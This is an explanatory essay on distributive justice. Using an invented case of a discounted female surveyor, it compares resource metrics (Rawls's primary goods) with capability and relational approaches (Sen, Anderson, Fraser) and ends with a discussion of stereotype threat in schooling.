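# Injustice that equal shares of resources leave in place, and why resource metrics miss it

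## Resources, capabilities and functioning as an equal

Maya and Tom, two invented surveyors, work for the same firm, earn the same salary, hold the same degree from the same university and have the same legal rights. Clients who meet them together put their questions to Tom, and when Maya answers, they look to him to see whether she is right. Her suggestions in meetings get no response until a man repeats them. After a few years of this, she no longer shares all she knows.

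The two have the same income, rights and schooling. Many people would still call Maya's situation unjust, and political philosophers disagree about how a theory of justice should account for it. One side argues that measuring justice by what each person holds misses cases like hers, and that giving her a larger share would not correct the injustice. The other side replies that the problem is too short a list of holdings. Both sides take most of their vocabulary from John Rawls, Amartya Sen and Elizabeth Anderson.

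### Metric and rule

A theory of distributive justice is an account of how people should share the benefits and burdens of living together. Robeyns (2011) explains in *The Capability Approach* that any such theory needs at least two parts. The *metric of justice* is what we compare between people when judging whether an arrangement is just, such as income or happiness. The *distributive rule* is how it should be distributed, such as equal amounts for all, enough for everyone, or priority to whoever has least.

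The two parts vary independently. Two people may both measure income, while one wants equal incomes and the other wants only that nobody falls below a minimum. Or both may want equality, one of incomes and the other of happiness. In Maya's case the metric is the part that matters. She and Tom already have equal income, rights and schooling, so a stricter rule for distributing those would change nothing.

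*Resources* here means goods external to the person: income, wealth, job opportunities, legal rights. A *resource metric* compares people only by the resources they hold, and philosophers call its defenders *resourcists*. The main rival is the capability approach, which Sen started. It supplies only a metric. Robeyns (2014), in *capabilitarian justice and meta-theoretical concerns*, notes that readers often mistake it for a theory that everyone should have enough, because two of its leading theorists, Anderson and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, combine it with that rule, though the metric doesn't require it. She also cites the philosopher Richard Arneson's warning that a metric is like one part of an engine, and the real test of a part is how the engine runs with it installed.

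### Rawls's primary goods

The debate centres on Rawls's resource metric. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) defended two principles for a society's main institutions. The first requires equal basic liberties for everyone. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and permits inequalities of income and power only where they benefit the least advantaged, a condition he called the difference principle. Applying that condition requires a metric to identify the least advantaged.

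Rawls's answer was *primary goods*: things that a rational person wants whatever else he or she wants, because more of them helps with almost any plan of life. The entry *Primary goods, social* (2015) in the Cambridge Rawls Lexicon, which Jon Mandle and David Reidy edited, reproduces his list:

- the basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and association
- freedom of movement and choice of occupation, against a background of diverse opportunities
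- the powers that go with offices and positions of responsibility
- income and wealth
- the social bases of self-respect

The last item is the one on which some resourcists rest their answer to cases like Maya's.

One of Rawls's two main reasons for measuring goods rather than happiness was practical. A utilitarian, who wants to maximise total happiness, has to put everyone's happiness on a common scale and add it up, and Rawls doubted that people could agree on how to do so. With primary goods, they need only identify the worst-off group and ask which combination of goods a member of that group would rationally prefer. Rawls admitted that this still takes some intuition.

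His other reason was respect for different ways of life. To measure how well people's lives are going, someone has to decide what counts as a good life, and a monk and a stockbroker will not agree. Rawls declined to "look behind the use which persons make" of their rights and opportunities. He thought citizens with opposed religions and ambitions could accept an index of goods as a public and objective standard, because it ranks no way of life above another. The index also leaves people responsible for their tastes. Someone who needs champagne to be as cheerful as a neighbour is on beer gets no extra income.

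Robeyns and Brighouse (2012), in their *Introduction* to a book comparing the two metrics, describe the primary goods approach as one that compares people's holdings without looking closely at what different people can do with them. This keeps the standard simple. Rawls made the comparison easier by assuming that everyone's physical needs and mental capacities lie within the normal range. He set severe disability aside as a hard case that might distract people by arousing pity, and argued that a principle of justice must first work among full and active participants in society.

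### Sen's objection

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen attacked that simplification in *Equality of What?* (1979), a lecture at Stanford. He described a man with a physical disability who finds it hard to move about (later writers usually describe him as using a wheelchair), and asked what the leading theories of the day would do for him.

Suppose a disabled man gets less happiness than other people from any given income, and an extra pound also adds less to his happiness than to theirs. A utilitarian will give him less money than the others, because the money yields more happiness elsewhere. Someone who wants to equalise total happiness will give him more, but not if a sunny temperament, low expectations or a consoling faith makes him as happy as other people. Rawls's difference principle gives him neither more nor less on account of his disability, since he holds the same goods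 as other people. Anyone who still thinks he has a claim to help, as Sen did, must base it on something other than his happiness or his share of goods.

Sen proposed that the man lacks a basic capability, the ability to move about. He also named the ability to feed, clothe and house oneself, and the power to take part in the social life of the community. He accused Rawls of a kind of "fetishism" for treating goods as if they were themselves a person's advantage, when advantage is a relation between a person and goods.

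Three main terms grew out of the lecture. A *functioning* is a state or activity of a person, such as being literate, being healthy, travelling or voting. A *capability* is a person's real opportunity to achieve a functioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a citizen who has the legal right to vote but lacks the capability because she lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no transport. *Conversion factors* are whatever affects how far a person can turn resources into functionings.

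If the wheelchair user and a neighbour who can walk each receive £30,000 a year, and the wheelchair, its repairs and taxis cost £6,000, he has £24,000 left for everything else, while his neighbour has £30,000 for the same things. Many buildings also remain closed to him however he spends the money. Three kinds of conversion factor affect him. His impairment is a personal factor. Steps, kerbs and buses without ramps are environmental factors. Social factors include norms, laws and other people's attitudes, such as an employer's belief that a man in a wheelchair cannot manage staff.

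Sen meant this point to apply beyond disability. People's needs vary with health, climate, working conditions and even body size, so equal goods give unequal real opportunities across the whole population. He conceded that an index of primary goods might serve quite well if people were much alike.

Robeyns reports that Rawls came to accept that his theory had to be extended to people with disabilities, although he never did this systematically. His followers also defend resources as the better public standard, because citizens can check who earns what, whereas finding out what each person is really able to do would take a great deal of information that is hard to verify. Anderson replies that capabilities can meet the test of publicity, and Arneson that justice matters more than publicity if the two conflict. Robeyns has asked whether Rawls's own list of primary goods passes the test, since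 it includes opportunities, which are also hard to observe. Some capabilities are easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a town hall has a ramp, but it is much harder to establish whether Maya's colleagues give her a fair hearing.

Sen's example has a limit that bears directly on Maya. The man in the wheelchair can benefit from more resources, such as a better chair, an adapted car or money for taxis. His case shows that *equal* shares can leave people with unequal capabilities, but a resourcist could accept that and give him a larger share. Sen remarked in the lecture that non-discrimination calls for information that neither happiness nor primary goods fully captures, but he then put the subject aside to concentrate on needs.

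### Relational equality

In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Elizabeth Anderson (1999) argued against the view, then dominant among egalitarian philosophers, that the aim of equality is to compensate people for undeserved bad luck, such as poor health or a lack of talent. She called this view luck egalitarianism and thought it had little to do with what egalitarian movements had fought for. Gay and lesbian people wanted to appear in public as who they were without shame or fear. Disabled people campaigned against inaccessible public spaces and against stereotypes of themselves as incompetent. On her account, such movements opposed a ranking of people as superior and inferior, and unequal shares of goods were largely a product of that ranking.

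This problem motivates *relational equality*, the view that equality is about how people stand to one another, and about shares only as far as they affect that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) now treats it as one of the two main strands of egalitarian thought, beside the distributive strand. In Anderson's version, which she called democratic equality, two people are equals when each accepts a duty to justify their conduct to the other on terms the other can accept, and both take mutual consultation and recognition for granted. Maya's clients do not take consulting her for granted, so by this standard she and Tom are unequal at work, whatever they are paid.

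Relational egalitarians disagree about what a society of equals requires. Some look at whether anyone has the power to subordinate others, and some at whether people are disposed to treat one another as equals. Maya's clients have no authority over her, so a test of power alone might miss her case, but a test of dispositions would include it.

Anderson used capabilities as her metric and the relational ideal to decide which capabilities count. She held that people have a claim, first, to whatever capabilities they need to avoid or escape oppressive relationships and, second, to those they need to function as equal citizens in a democracy. She needed both claims because the second alone would give egalitarians no ground to object to forced clitoridectomy, by which men control women in private life, and the first alone would give them none to object to the glass ceiling that keeps successful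 women out of the top jobs. People have no claim to capabilities that serve neither purpose, such as skill at cards.

Citizenship in her sense covers work, shops, streets, schools and public transport as well as voting, and it includes the ability to appear in public without shame. *Functioning as an equal* means taking part in civic, economic and social life without being treated as an inferior. Her distributive rule is mostly one of sufficiency, meaning that people should have effective access, over a whole life, to the level of functioning they need to stand as equals. That level is strict equality for votes, but for literacy it is only what people need to get by in public life.

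Anderson accepted that resources matter. She held that everyone must have enough to avoid oppression, and that people who cannot use their legs may need more than others, including wheelchairs and specially adapted vans. But capabilities also depend on social relations, norms and the layout of public spaces, as well as on traits that can change, such as confidence. She noted that feminists work against the low self-esteem women can acquire by internalising norms of femininity, and that gay people need others to stop holding them in contempt. She concluded that redistributing divisible goods could not by itself win these groups the freedoms they seek. Her 1999 discussion of this point was a couple of pages long and consisted mostly of examples, but *Justifying the capabilities approach to justice* (Anderson 2012) later defended the capability metric at length against the philosopher Thomas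 Pogge.

Such injustices arise in different ways. *Psychosocial injustice* works through stigma, stereotypes and expectations, and through their effects on the people subjected to them. Maya suffers it when clients doubt her word because she is a woman, and again when she begins to keep correct answers to herself. *Structural injustice* results from institutions, norms and many people's ordinary conduct acting together, often with no single wrongdoer. Maya suffers it if the firm promotes whichever surveyors clients ask for by name, because clients, managers and the promotion rule then combine to hold her back, though nobody intends this.

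## Why a measure of resources misses some injustices

Clients look to Tom to see whether Maya is right, but nobody could learn this from her payslip, degree certificate or legal rights. Anderson used facts of this kind against resource metrics in *Justifying the capabilities approach to justice* (2010). Her argument combines a point of logic with a moral judgement. Most of the dispute is about the judgement, because resourcists have little to say against the logic.

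### Anderson's argument

Anderson gives four reasons for preferring capabilities to resources. Capabilities are ends, and resources are only means to them. A capability metric also handles discrimination against disabled people better, responds to differences between individuals that matter to democracy, and gives officials better guidance on running public services, especially schools and health care.

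Injustices like Maya's are among the differences that matter to democracy. Nine's *Measuring Justice*, a review of the book that contains the essay, quotes the main passage, where Anderson writes that "informal social norms and expectations" affect how far people can turn their resources into functionings with "democratic import". Informal norms are those that no law or company policy sets, like the clients' habit of checking with Tom. The phrase "democratic import" limits the argument to functionings that people need to stand as equals.

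In a society of equals, everyone must be able to function as an equal. Whether a person can do so depends on her resources and on how other people respond when she uses them. A resource metric includes only the resources, so two people can score the same even though only one of them can function as an equal. For example, a surveying degree is useful partly because clients take its holder's word on technical matters. Tom and Maya have identical degrees, but clients take Tom's word and mostly don't take Maya's. A list of who holds which degree would not show this difference.

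Anderson also gives a physical example, the disabled parking bay, which is wider than usual so that a driver can unfold a wheelchair next to the car. She takes resourcists to offer everyone the same standard package of goods, whatever their individual needs, and argues that no single "unbiased" bay could go into that package, because only some drivers need the width. Nine replies that a resourcist need not accept this, since the standard item could be a car park with a few wide bays, and a standard workplace could come with money for adapting it to particular workers. She grants that standard packages will never follow individual needs as closely as a capability metric does. Nine's solution works for parking because planners know how to build a wide bay, but it is less clear what anyone could add to Maya's package so that clients believed her.

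The argument about norms doesn't depend on Anderson's general presumption that principles of justice should concern ends rather than means. Kelleher (2013) defends capability metrics in *Capabilities versus Resources* but thinks this presumption settles little. He points out that Louis Kaplow, a critic of both metrics, has used it against capabilities, since a capability is only the ability to achieve some worthwhile end. Anderson could give up the presumption and still hold that other people's conduct affects what Maya can do with her degree.

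### Same shares, same score

Let x be the full list of shares in a society, recording each person's income, rights and schooling. A resource metric is a function M(x), so its value depends only on x.

1. A resource metric M depends only on x.
2. If two societies have the same x, M gives them the same score.
3. Two societies can have the same x although one of them is unjust and the other is not.
4. In such a case, M gives a just society and an unjust one the same score.

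Imagine two copies of Maya's firm, with the same staff, salaries, degrees and rights. In one, clients put their questions to whichever surveyor is nearer. In the other, they treat Maya as her actual clients do. M gives both firms the same score.

Rules of equality, sufficiency and priority all start from the metric's scores, so two firms with identical scores either both pass or both fail each rule. Claiming that only one of the firms treats its staff unjustly requires information other than those scores.

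Step 2 follows from the definition of a function, so a resourcist has to dispute step 3. One way is to argue that the shares in the two firms differ because Maya lacks some good that belongs on the list. Whether this reply works depends on how many goods the list can include and still be a list of resources. The other way is to accept that the shares are the same and deny that Maya suffers an injustice.

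Sen said that judging people's advantage by primary goods alone gives a "partially blind morality". Kelleher describes how a resourcist can agree that the man in the wheelchair is worse off than his neighbour, and that other people ought to help him, but deny that justice requires it. Pogge, the leading resourcist, speaks of duties of humanity or solidarity, which may be stringent even though nobody has a right to have them performed. Kelleher thinks this greatly weakens Sen's example. To show that the man has a claim of justice, a capability theorist must also show that other people can reasonably be made to bear the cost.

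This defence is weaker for Maya than for the man in the wheelchair, because other people's conduct causes all of her difficulty, while his impairment may be nobody's doing. Nine reports that Pogge himself thinks natural differences become a concern of justice once human institutions disadvantage the people who have them. Anderson, too, limits justice to claims by which particular people can hold others to account for their behaviour. Maya can make such a claim on clients who disregard her professional judgement because she is a woman. Someone with a painful inherited illness may have no one to hold to account.

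In *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, Pogge (2002) discusses how an assessment of justice can also leave out who holds which share. Suppose that in two societies half of the people hold 60 units of resources each and the other half hold 40 each. In one society, men and women are equally common in both halves. In the other, every man holds 60 and every woman 40. The two societies are equally just under what economists call the anonymity condition, which counts only the pattern of shares and not who holds them. Many theorists have seemed to accept this condition, but Pogge thinks that on reflection most theorists, Sen included, would reject it because of cases like this. One might defend the condition by arguing that women could end up with all the small shares only if the institutions favoured men, so the institutions would already be open to criticism. Pogge answers that such patterns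 often come from cultural practices and attitudes instead.

A resourcist who gives up the anonymity condition can object when women hold most of the small shares. But this gives them no grounds to object to Maya's situation, because her share is the same size as Tom's.

### Fraser's banker

Maya's case is partly one of hurt and discouragement, and a sceptic might say that both are common in professional life. In her Stanford lectures, *Social Justice in the Age of Identity Politics* (1996), the political philosopher Nancy Fraser gave the simpler example of an African-American banker on Wall Street who cannot get a taxi to pick him up.

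The banker has a high income, a good education, a powerful job and the same legal rights as other citizens. A resource metric would place him well above most people in the city, probably including the drivers who pass him. According to Fraser, many theorists of distributive justice assume that a fair distribution of resources and rights is enough to prevent what she calls *misrecognition*, in which a society's settled ways of interpreting and valuing people deny some of them the standing of full partners in social life. She concludes that a theory of justice must examine these cultural patterns as well as the distribution of rights and goods.

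Fraser pairs the banker with a skilled white industrial worker who loses his job when a speculative merger closes his factory. Nobody looks down on him for being white, male or skilled. He suffers because of how the economy works, and a theory that dealt only with respect would miss his case, just as a resource metric misses the banker's. She therefore wants a theory of justice to cover both distribution and recognition, without treating either as a form of the other.

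Both men fall short of the standard that Fraser calls *participatory parity*, under which social arrangements must permit all adult members of society to interact as peers. In her account, parity requires equal legal rights and at least two further conditions. The "objective" condition is that material resources are distributed in a way that gives people independence and a voice, which rules out deprivation, exploitation and gross disparities of wealth, income and leisure. The "intersubjective" condition is that a society's established cultural patterns express equal respect for everyone and give everyone an equal opportunity to win esteem. The banker's society meets the objective condition in his case but not the intersubjective one, and the reverse is true for the factory worker. Fraser leaves open how much economic inequality is compatible with parity, treating it as a matter for further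 investigation.

Parity gives everyone an equal right to seek esteem under fair conditions. It does not give everyone a right to be admired, which would make esteem meaningless. Maya can claim that clients should judge her work as they would judge Tom's, but not that they should think her a brilliant surveyor.

Fraser also insists that misrecognition is an injury to a person's status, located in social relations rather than in anyone's mind. The banker suffers an injustice even if his self-respect is intact. She argues that placing the harm in victims' damaged self-image comes close to blaming them for it, while placing it in the prejudices of those who mistreat them seems to require policing beliefs. She adds that a claim of justice based on a psychological theory fails if the theory is false. On her account, anyone who wants to show an injustice has to point to impediments that other people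 can verify, such as taxis stopping less often for black customers than for white ones.

Fraser's approach leaves out part of what the term psychosocial injustice covers. Her case against the clients would be just as strong if Maya had not lost confidence. The approach also sets aside isolated rudeness. One client who talks past Maya would not deny her parity, but clients across the trade would if they did so habitually.

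Pogge's own definitions suggest an objection to the banker example. Pogge says that resourcists can look at the goods people have access to, rather than those they possess. If taxi rides are a good and drivers refuse to carry the banker, he has less access to it than a white colleague, and a resource metric might show that. How far resourcists can take this reply is part of the dispute about the length of the list. Maya's case is harder to describe in terms of access, since she lacks other people's trust in her judgement, which no shop or public office supplies.

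### Stigma as a conversion rate

Sen used the man in the wheelchair to argue that the same goods do different amounts for different people. This can be written as b = f(x, z), where b is what a person is able to do or be, x is now that one person's share, and z stands for the conversion factors, including other people's attitudes. In *Core Ideas and the Framework*, a chapter of her later book on the approach, Robeyns places conversion factors in the core that every capability theory must include. A resource metric measures x and ignores z.

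Suppose Maya's firm gives its male surveyors, as a group, 50 minutes a month to present proposals to managers, and gives its female surveyors the same. The managers listen to everything the men say and to 60 per cent of what the women say. The functioning here is getting a hearing, measured in minutes. The men get 50 minutes of hearing, and the women get 50 × 0.6 = 30. Anyone who compares only the minutes allotted will conclude that the two groups are equal.

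More time for the women can make up the difference if the managers keep listening to 60 per cent of what they say. The women would need 50 ÷ 0.6, or about 83.3 minutes. But if the managers lose patience and never give the women more than 40 minutes of attention in a month, however long they speak, the women's results would be as follows.

| Women's allotted minutes | Minutes heard, with no limit | Minutes heard, with a limit of 40 |
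|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 30 |
| 66.7 | 40 | 40 |
| 83.3 | 50 | 40 |
| 200 | 120 | 40 |

Without the limit, the gap is a matter of price, and a large enough share of resources for the women would close it. The limit keeps them below the men's 50 minutes however large their share is.

Even without a limit, closing the gap by adjusting shares has a drawback that the table leaves out. In a 100-minute meeting, both groups are heard for 37.5 minutes if the women speak for 62.5 minutes and the men for 37.5. Compared with equal speaking time, the men are heard for 12.5 minutes less and the women for 7.5 minutes more, so the managers take in less overall. If the managers listened to the women as they listen to the men, equal speaking time would let both groups be heard for 50 minutes, and nobody would lose anything.

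Giving women more speaking time may also change the conversion rate. Some colleagues may take the extra time as evidence that women cannot make a point briefly, and pay less attention than before. If the rate falls from 60 to 50 per cent, 83.3 minutes of speaking produce only about 41.7 minutes of hearing. Pogge raised a related worry about the capability approach, that a criterion of justice may stigmatise people by identifying them as less well endowed by nature.

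These figures are invented, and getting a hearing cannot really be counted in minutes. The example shows only that the effect of a larger share depends on the form of f, and that nobody can work out that form by looking at shares. That form may also differ from one functioning to another for the same person. The banker can get round the drivers by hiring a car, so his wealth does help him get across town. It may not help him at all to hail a taxi in the street as other people do.

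### Three claims about shares

When critics say that resource metrics miss injustices such as stigma, they may be making any of three claims:

- that a measure of shares does not detect the injustice
- that the injustice does not consist in how shares are distributed
- that changing the shares would not remedy it

People often run these together, and an argument for one of them is not yet an argument for the others.

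In Sen's example, a man in a wheelchair has the same income as his neighbour, so comparing their incomes does not show the injustice, even though a larger income would do much to solve his problem. Philosophers disagree about whether the injustice lies in the size of his share. Some say his share is too small for his needs, while Sen holds that what matters is what the man is able to do, and that money is one way of improving it.

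Stolen wages, by contrast, do show up in a measure of resources. Suppose a clerk is owed £2,500 for a month's work and her employer keeps back £500. Comparing her pay with her colleagues' will show the loss, and repayment will make up for most of it. Even so, the injustice doesn't consist in how much each person ends up with. If an aunt gives her £500, she has the right amount again, but the employer has still robbed her and still owes her the money. An employer who took money only from the best-paid clerk would make incomes in the office more equal, but he would still be stealing.

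With stigma, all three claims can be true together. The clearest way to test whether the injustice consists in shares is to vary one thing at a time. The two copies of Maya's firm have the same shares, but only one has the injustice. If the women in that firm are then given 83.3 minutes, they get as much hearing as the men, but they have to talk for longer to get it because the managers still think less of them and discount what they say. Relational egalitarians conclude that the wrong lies in how the managers treat the women. Anyone who thinks the extra minutes put everything right would have to say that the managers' attitude was a problem only because it reduced the women's hearing.

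| Case | Would a comparison of shares show it? | Does the injustice consist in shares? | Would a larger share remedy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user with an equal income | No | Philosophers disagree | Largely |
| Clerk whose employer keeps back wages | Usually | No | Largely, if the employer pays |
| Factory worker who loses his job | Yes | Largely | Largely |
| Women whom managers discount, with equal time | No | No | Only in part, and sometimes not at all |

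In practice, resource metrics detect more injustice than the examples of equal shares suggest, because stigma usually affects people's shares as well. *Recognising Capabilities* (Pearl 2025), a study of law and disadvantage, argues that a lack of recognition makes it harder for people to obtain resources, since officials and other gatekeepers treat them worse, and harder to turn the resources they get into secure functionings. Only the first harm shows up in a list of holdings. For example, disabled people in the United Kingdom are about twice as likely to live in poverty as other working-age adults, and an ordinary income survey shows this.

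Fraser agrees that cases of pure misrecognition are rare. She thinks nearly every oppressed group suffers from both kinds of injustice, with race and gender near the middle of the range. This rarity doesn't refute the same-shares argument, which needs only one pair of societies with equal shares and unequal justice, but it does affect how much the argument matters. If stigma nearly always lowered people's incomes in proportion to its severity, income would be a fairly good indicator of stigma, even though the two are different things. A resource metric does worst where governments have already equalised shares, because the remaining injustice doesn't show up as unequal holdings.

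On Fraser's view, redistribution can be part of the remedy for an injustice that did not begin in the economy. She notes that gay and lesbian people who come out may put their livelihoods at risk, as may heterosexual people who openly defend them. Economic security would let more people challenge the norms that harm gay and lesbian people. She adds that in some political climates, winning economic equality may be easier than confronting the anxieties behind homophobia.

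Resourcists may still have the right theory of *distributive* justice. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and theories of justice*, distributive justice is always about who gets what, whereas social justice may also concern respect, recognition and the attitudes that institutions express. Its example is a society with a shared norm against interracial love, where anyone who shows disapproval of an interracial couple acts on an unjust norm. The couple may have everything that a distributive theory would assign to them. A resourcist could accept all this and reply that the metric was only ever meant for comparing shares, so its failure to detect such injustices is not a defect. The resourcist would then need a separate account of the rest of justice.

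### What a capability metric shows

In the example of the meeting, a capability metric compares the women's 30 minutes of hearing with the men's 50, and so shows a gap that a comparison of allotted time misses. This is the improvement Anderson wanted, but it depends on including the right functioning. An index built from literacy, nutrition and life expectancy could give Maya and Tom identical scores. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes being treated as a person of equal worth, and Pearl reports that Nussbaum thinks some capabilities are adequately secure only when people have them equally. A metric that included equal treatment could cover Maya's case, but someone would first have to judge that it belongs on the list.

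Another difficulty is that people may decline to use an opportunity. Maya now keeps some of what she knows to herself. An observer who sees that she attends every meeting and is free to speak might conclude that she has the same capability as Tom and chooses not to use it. Pogge points out that both approaches have this problem, because it is hard to say what people have access to when social conditioning or pressure keeps them from using it. Davis (2024), an economist, argues that stigma also limits people's ability to develop their capabilities, an effect he calls capability devaluation. If he is right, part of the damage happens over years, and an observer who measures people's opportunities today has to ask how past stigma shaped them.

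Once the right functioning is on the list and properly measured, the same-shares argument applies to capabilities too. A capability metric depends on b alone, so it gives the same score to any two people with the same b. One group of surveyors may get 30 minutes of hearing because managers ignore two-fifths of what they say. Another group may get 30 minutes because they were given only 30 minutes to speak, although everyone listened. A surveyor with a stammer may get through only 60 per cent as much as his colleagues in the same time, although managers attend to every word. All of them fall 20 minutes short of the men. Prejudice explains only the first shortfall, and an unequal share explains the second. The surveyor with the stammer may need more time, but nobody in the meeting has treated him with contempt.

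Anderson holds that even if some state of affairs would be best for the world, it does not follow that anyone has the standing to demand it of others. A shortfall in capability is a state of affairs, so anyone who calls it an injustice must also say who owes what to whom, and the size of the gap does not determine that. Kelleher makes the same point against capability theorists who choose a metric first and leave the duties for later. He includes Anderson, who claims that one can justify her capability theory without first settling what justice requires in taxation.

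A capability metric can also miss an injustice. When the women have 83.3 minutes to speak and the managers still discount what they say, both groups have 50 minutes of hearing, so the metric shows equality. A capability theorist might reasonably answer that being heard without having to speak for longer is a separate functioning, which the women still lack. But the theorist adds that functioning only after noticing what is wrong with the managers' conduct, and would have no reason to add it without a view about how people ought to treat one another.

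Fraser has similar doubts about capabilities as a complete account. In *From Redistribution to Recognition?*, Fraser (1997) grouped Sen with Rawls as theorists of socioeconomic injustice, which she contrasted with cultural injustice. A year earlier, though, she had acknowledged that Sen counts appearing in public without shame among the functionings that matter. Pearl's criticism is milder. Capability theorists do allow for social structures, but she thinks they often leave these implicit, so she proposes building Fraser's parity of participation into capability analysis. An investigator would then look at how laws and institutions rank people as well as at what those people can do.

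Sen proposed capabilities as a way to compare people's overall advantages. Rawls's difference principle uses income and wealth for this. Sen never claimed that capabilities were enough. *Measuring Justice* (Valentini 2011), another review of the same book, quotes his reply to the book's authors, where he says that the capability perspective cannot replace the special status of liberty or "the demands of procedural fairness" in Rawls's theory. Whether Maya's clients are treating her fairly is a question about procedure, and knowing exactly how much less of a hearing she gets than Tom would not answer it.

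## Stereotype threat in schools with equal resources

Education is a good place to compare the two metrics because governments can come close to equalising what they spend on each child's schooling. The editors of the book that contains Anderson's essay asked several contributors to compare the metrics in one area of policy each, and Brighouse and Unterhalter (2010) took schools in *Education for primary goods or for capabilities?*. They ask the reader to imagine becoming education minister in a revolutionary government, able to rebuild the school system at will and without resistance. The minister wants educational opportunities to be just, but first has to decide what those opportunities consist of.

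A resourcist minister might treat education as a primary good. This step needs some argument, because Rawls did not take it and designed his theory for a society in which nobody has a severe and lasting impairment. Children also need different amounts of teaching to reach the same level. Unlike Pogge, who worries about stigma, Brighouse and Unterhalter think schools can recognise these differences without stigmatising anyone.

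Education can have instrumental, positional and intrinsic value. A girl's maths lessons have instrumental value because they help her get other things, such as a job or a fair deal on a loan. They have positional value because a good exam result helps her more when fewer people have one. They have intrinsic value if understanding a proof is worth something in itself. A girl who has the same teacher, books and hours as the boy beside her may get less of all three kinds of value if she spends many lessons worrying that a mistake will confirm the stereotype that girls are bad at maths.

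Brighouse and Unterhalter conclude that neither metric is enough on its own, and that even the two together leave much unresolved. They offer no third metric and call for more work.

They cite *Race and the Schooling of Black Americans*, a 1992 essay by the psychologist Claude Steele. The essay introduced the idea that psychologists now call stereotype threat, though it did not use the name. Brighouse (2007) had drawn on the essay three years before they did, in *Equality of Opportunity and Complex Equality*, while discussing why Black American children score lower than white children on school tests.

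### A gap that spending does not explain

White children in the United States come on average from wealthier homes and attend better-funded schools, but Brighouse reports that a substantial gap in scores remains after researchers control for household income, household wealth and what they know about the effects of school funding. The gap also remains within single school districts, so racism peculiar to one region cannot account for it. It becomes much smaller, but does not disappear, when researchers control for the income and wealth of the children's grandparents.

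The findings about grandparents give resourcists some support. When researchers measured wealth over a longer period, they found that unequal family resources accounted for part of the gap between children who had seemed to have equal resources.

Brighouse sets genetic explanations aside and lists several others for the remainder: discrimination in the courts and in the housing, labour and credit markets, teachers who expect less of Black pupils, differences in family structure, and classmates who reward one another for defying the school. He thinks these probably interact. If Black workers can expect a lower return on their schooling, studying looks less worthwhile, and friends who think the same reinforce that view. He says that nobody has the evidence to tell which cause matters most.

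He takes from Steele the idea that schools offer to value Black pupils on the condition that they first master the ways of mainstream America, which in practice means white America, and give up many of their own, from styles of speech to preferences. White pupils do not face this requirement. A Black pupil and a white pupil in the same classroom, with the same money spent on each, therefore have to give up different amounts for the same education. In Sen's terms, the requirement is a social conversion factor.

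A school that lets children keep their own ways of speaking and behaving may leave them worse prepared for the job market, because employers also expect them to change, while a school that trains them for the job market may loosen their ties to their families. Brighouse had earlier resolved this dilemma in favour of equal prospects for income and interesting work, a position he also attributes to Rawls. In 2007 he calls that position wrong, or at least in need of far more justification, because what matters is a child's prospect of a flourishing life, and for some children the loss of connection may outweigh the gain in income. He adds that adapting schools to these children may be difficult without being expensive. On his account, educators lacked a method for doing this, and a larger budget would not by itself have provided one.

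### How the threat is meant to work

Stereotype threat works through what pupils think, unlike the cultural burden that Brighouse describes, which would exist even if no pupil thought about it. Steele wrote in 1992 that Black students risk failing a test like anyone else, but also fear that in other people's eyes "their full humanity could fall with a poor answer".

Stereotype threat starts with a stereotype that the student knows about. Goguen stresses in *Expanding Our Picture of Stereotype Threat* that the student does not have to believe it, and need only worry that other people might judge her by it. The student then faces a task that seems to measure the ability in question. In one experiment Goguen describes, girls did worse on an exercise when researchers called it geometry than when they called it drawing. In another, Black students did worse at a golf task after hearing that it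 measured "sports intelligence", and white students did worse at the same task after hearing that it measured "natural athletic ability". If the golf result is sound, the effect requires only a stereotype that fits the task, not a history of oppression.

The worry makes the student try harder. She wants to prove the stereotype wrong, so while solving the problems she also watches for mistakes and tries to control her feelings about them. Simply Psychology's *Stereotype Threat* describes the effect in terms of working memory, which holds information while a person reasons. She makes more mistakes on a hard test because she needs that memory for the problems. An easy test leaves some to spare, and the extra effort may even raise her score.

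In the long run she may withdraw. Goguen describes students who stop caring how well they do, and others who drop the class or choose a different degree. If the pressure lasts, a student may stop thinking of herself as someone who does maths, which psychologists call dis-identification. She may instead stay in maths but distance herself from traits associated with her group. In one study, women read an article in the journal *Science* that suggested a biological limit to women's ability in maths. They then distanced themselves more than a comparison group did from traits such as wearing make-up, showing emotion and having children.

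An experiment on stereotype threat resembles the two copies of Maya's firm. Researchers give two groups of students the same test, room and time limit, and change only a sentence or two of the instructions. If one group then does worse, something other than resources has affected what its members could do. That result would be a laboratory example of the philosophers' same-shares case, which helps to explain why stereotype threat appeals to critics of resource metrics.

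### Steele and Aronson's experiment

Steele and his colleague Joshua Aronson reported the best-known experiments in 1995. In the first, 114 Black and white undergraduates at Stanford University took a half-hour test of difficult verbal questions from the Graduate Record Examination, which American universities use to select postgraduates. The researchers told some students that the questions were a problem-solving task that did not measure ability, and told others that they were a test of verbal ability (Tomeh and Sackett, 2022). Steele and Aronson adjusted the results for students' earlier scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test. After the adjustment, Black students who were told the test measured their ability did worse than white students who were told the same, and worse than Black students who were told it did not. Among students who were told it was only a task, Black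 and white scores were about equal.

The equal scores were adjusted scores, so they do not show that the gap between Black and white students disappears when the threat does. Many readers thought they did, a mistake that Paul Sackett, Chaitra Hardison and Michael Cullen pointed out in 2004.

Suppose the white students in such an experiment average 700 on the SAT and the Black students 650, and that every 50 SAT points go with two more correct answers on the new test. To work out how each group would have done with an SAT score of 675, the researcher subtracts one correct answer from the white average and adds one to the Black average.

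| Description of the test | White students, actual | Black students, actual | White students, adjusted | Black students, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving task | 14 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Test of ability | 14 | 9 | 13 | 10 |

In these invented figures, white students answer two more questions correctly than Black students even when the researcher calls the test a task. The adjusted scores are equal because the SAT scores predict that gap. Under stereotype threat, the gap is five. The experiment supports the claim that Black students do better when the same test is called a task, with 12 correct answers instead of 9. It doesn't support the claim that stereotype threat accounts for the whole difference between Black and white students.

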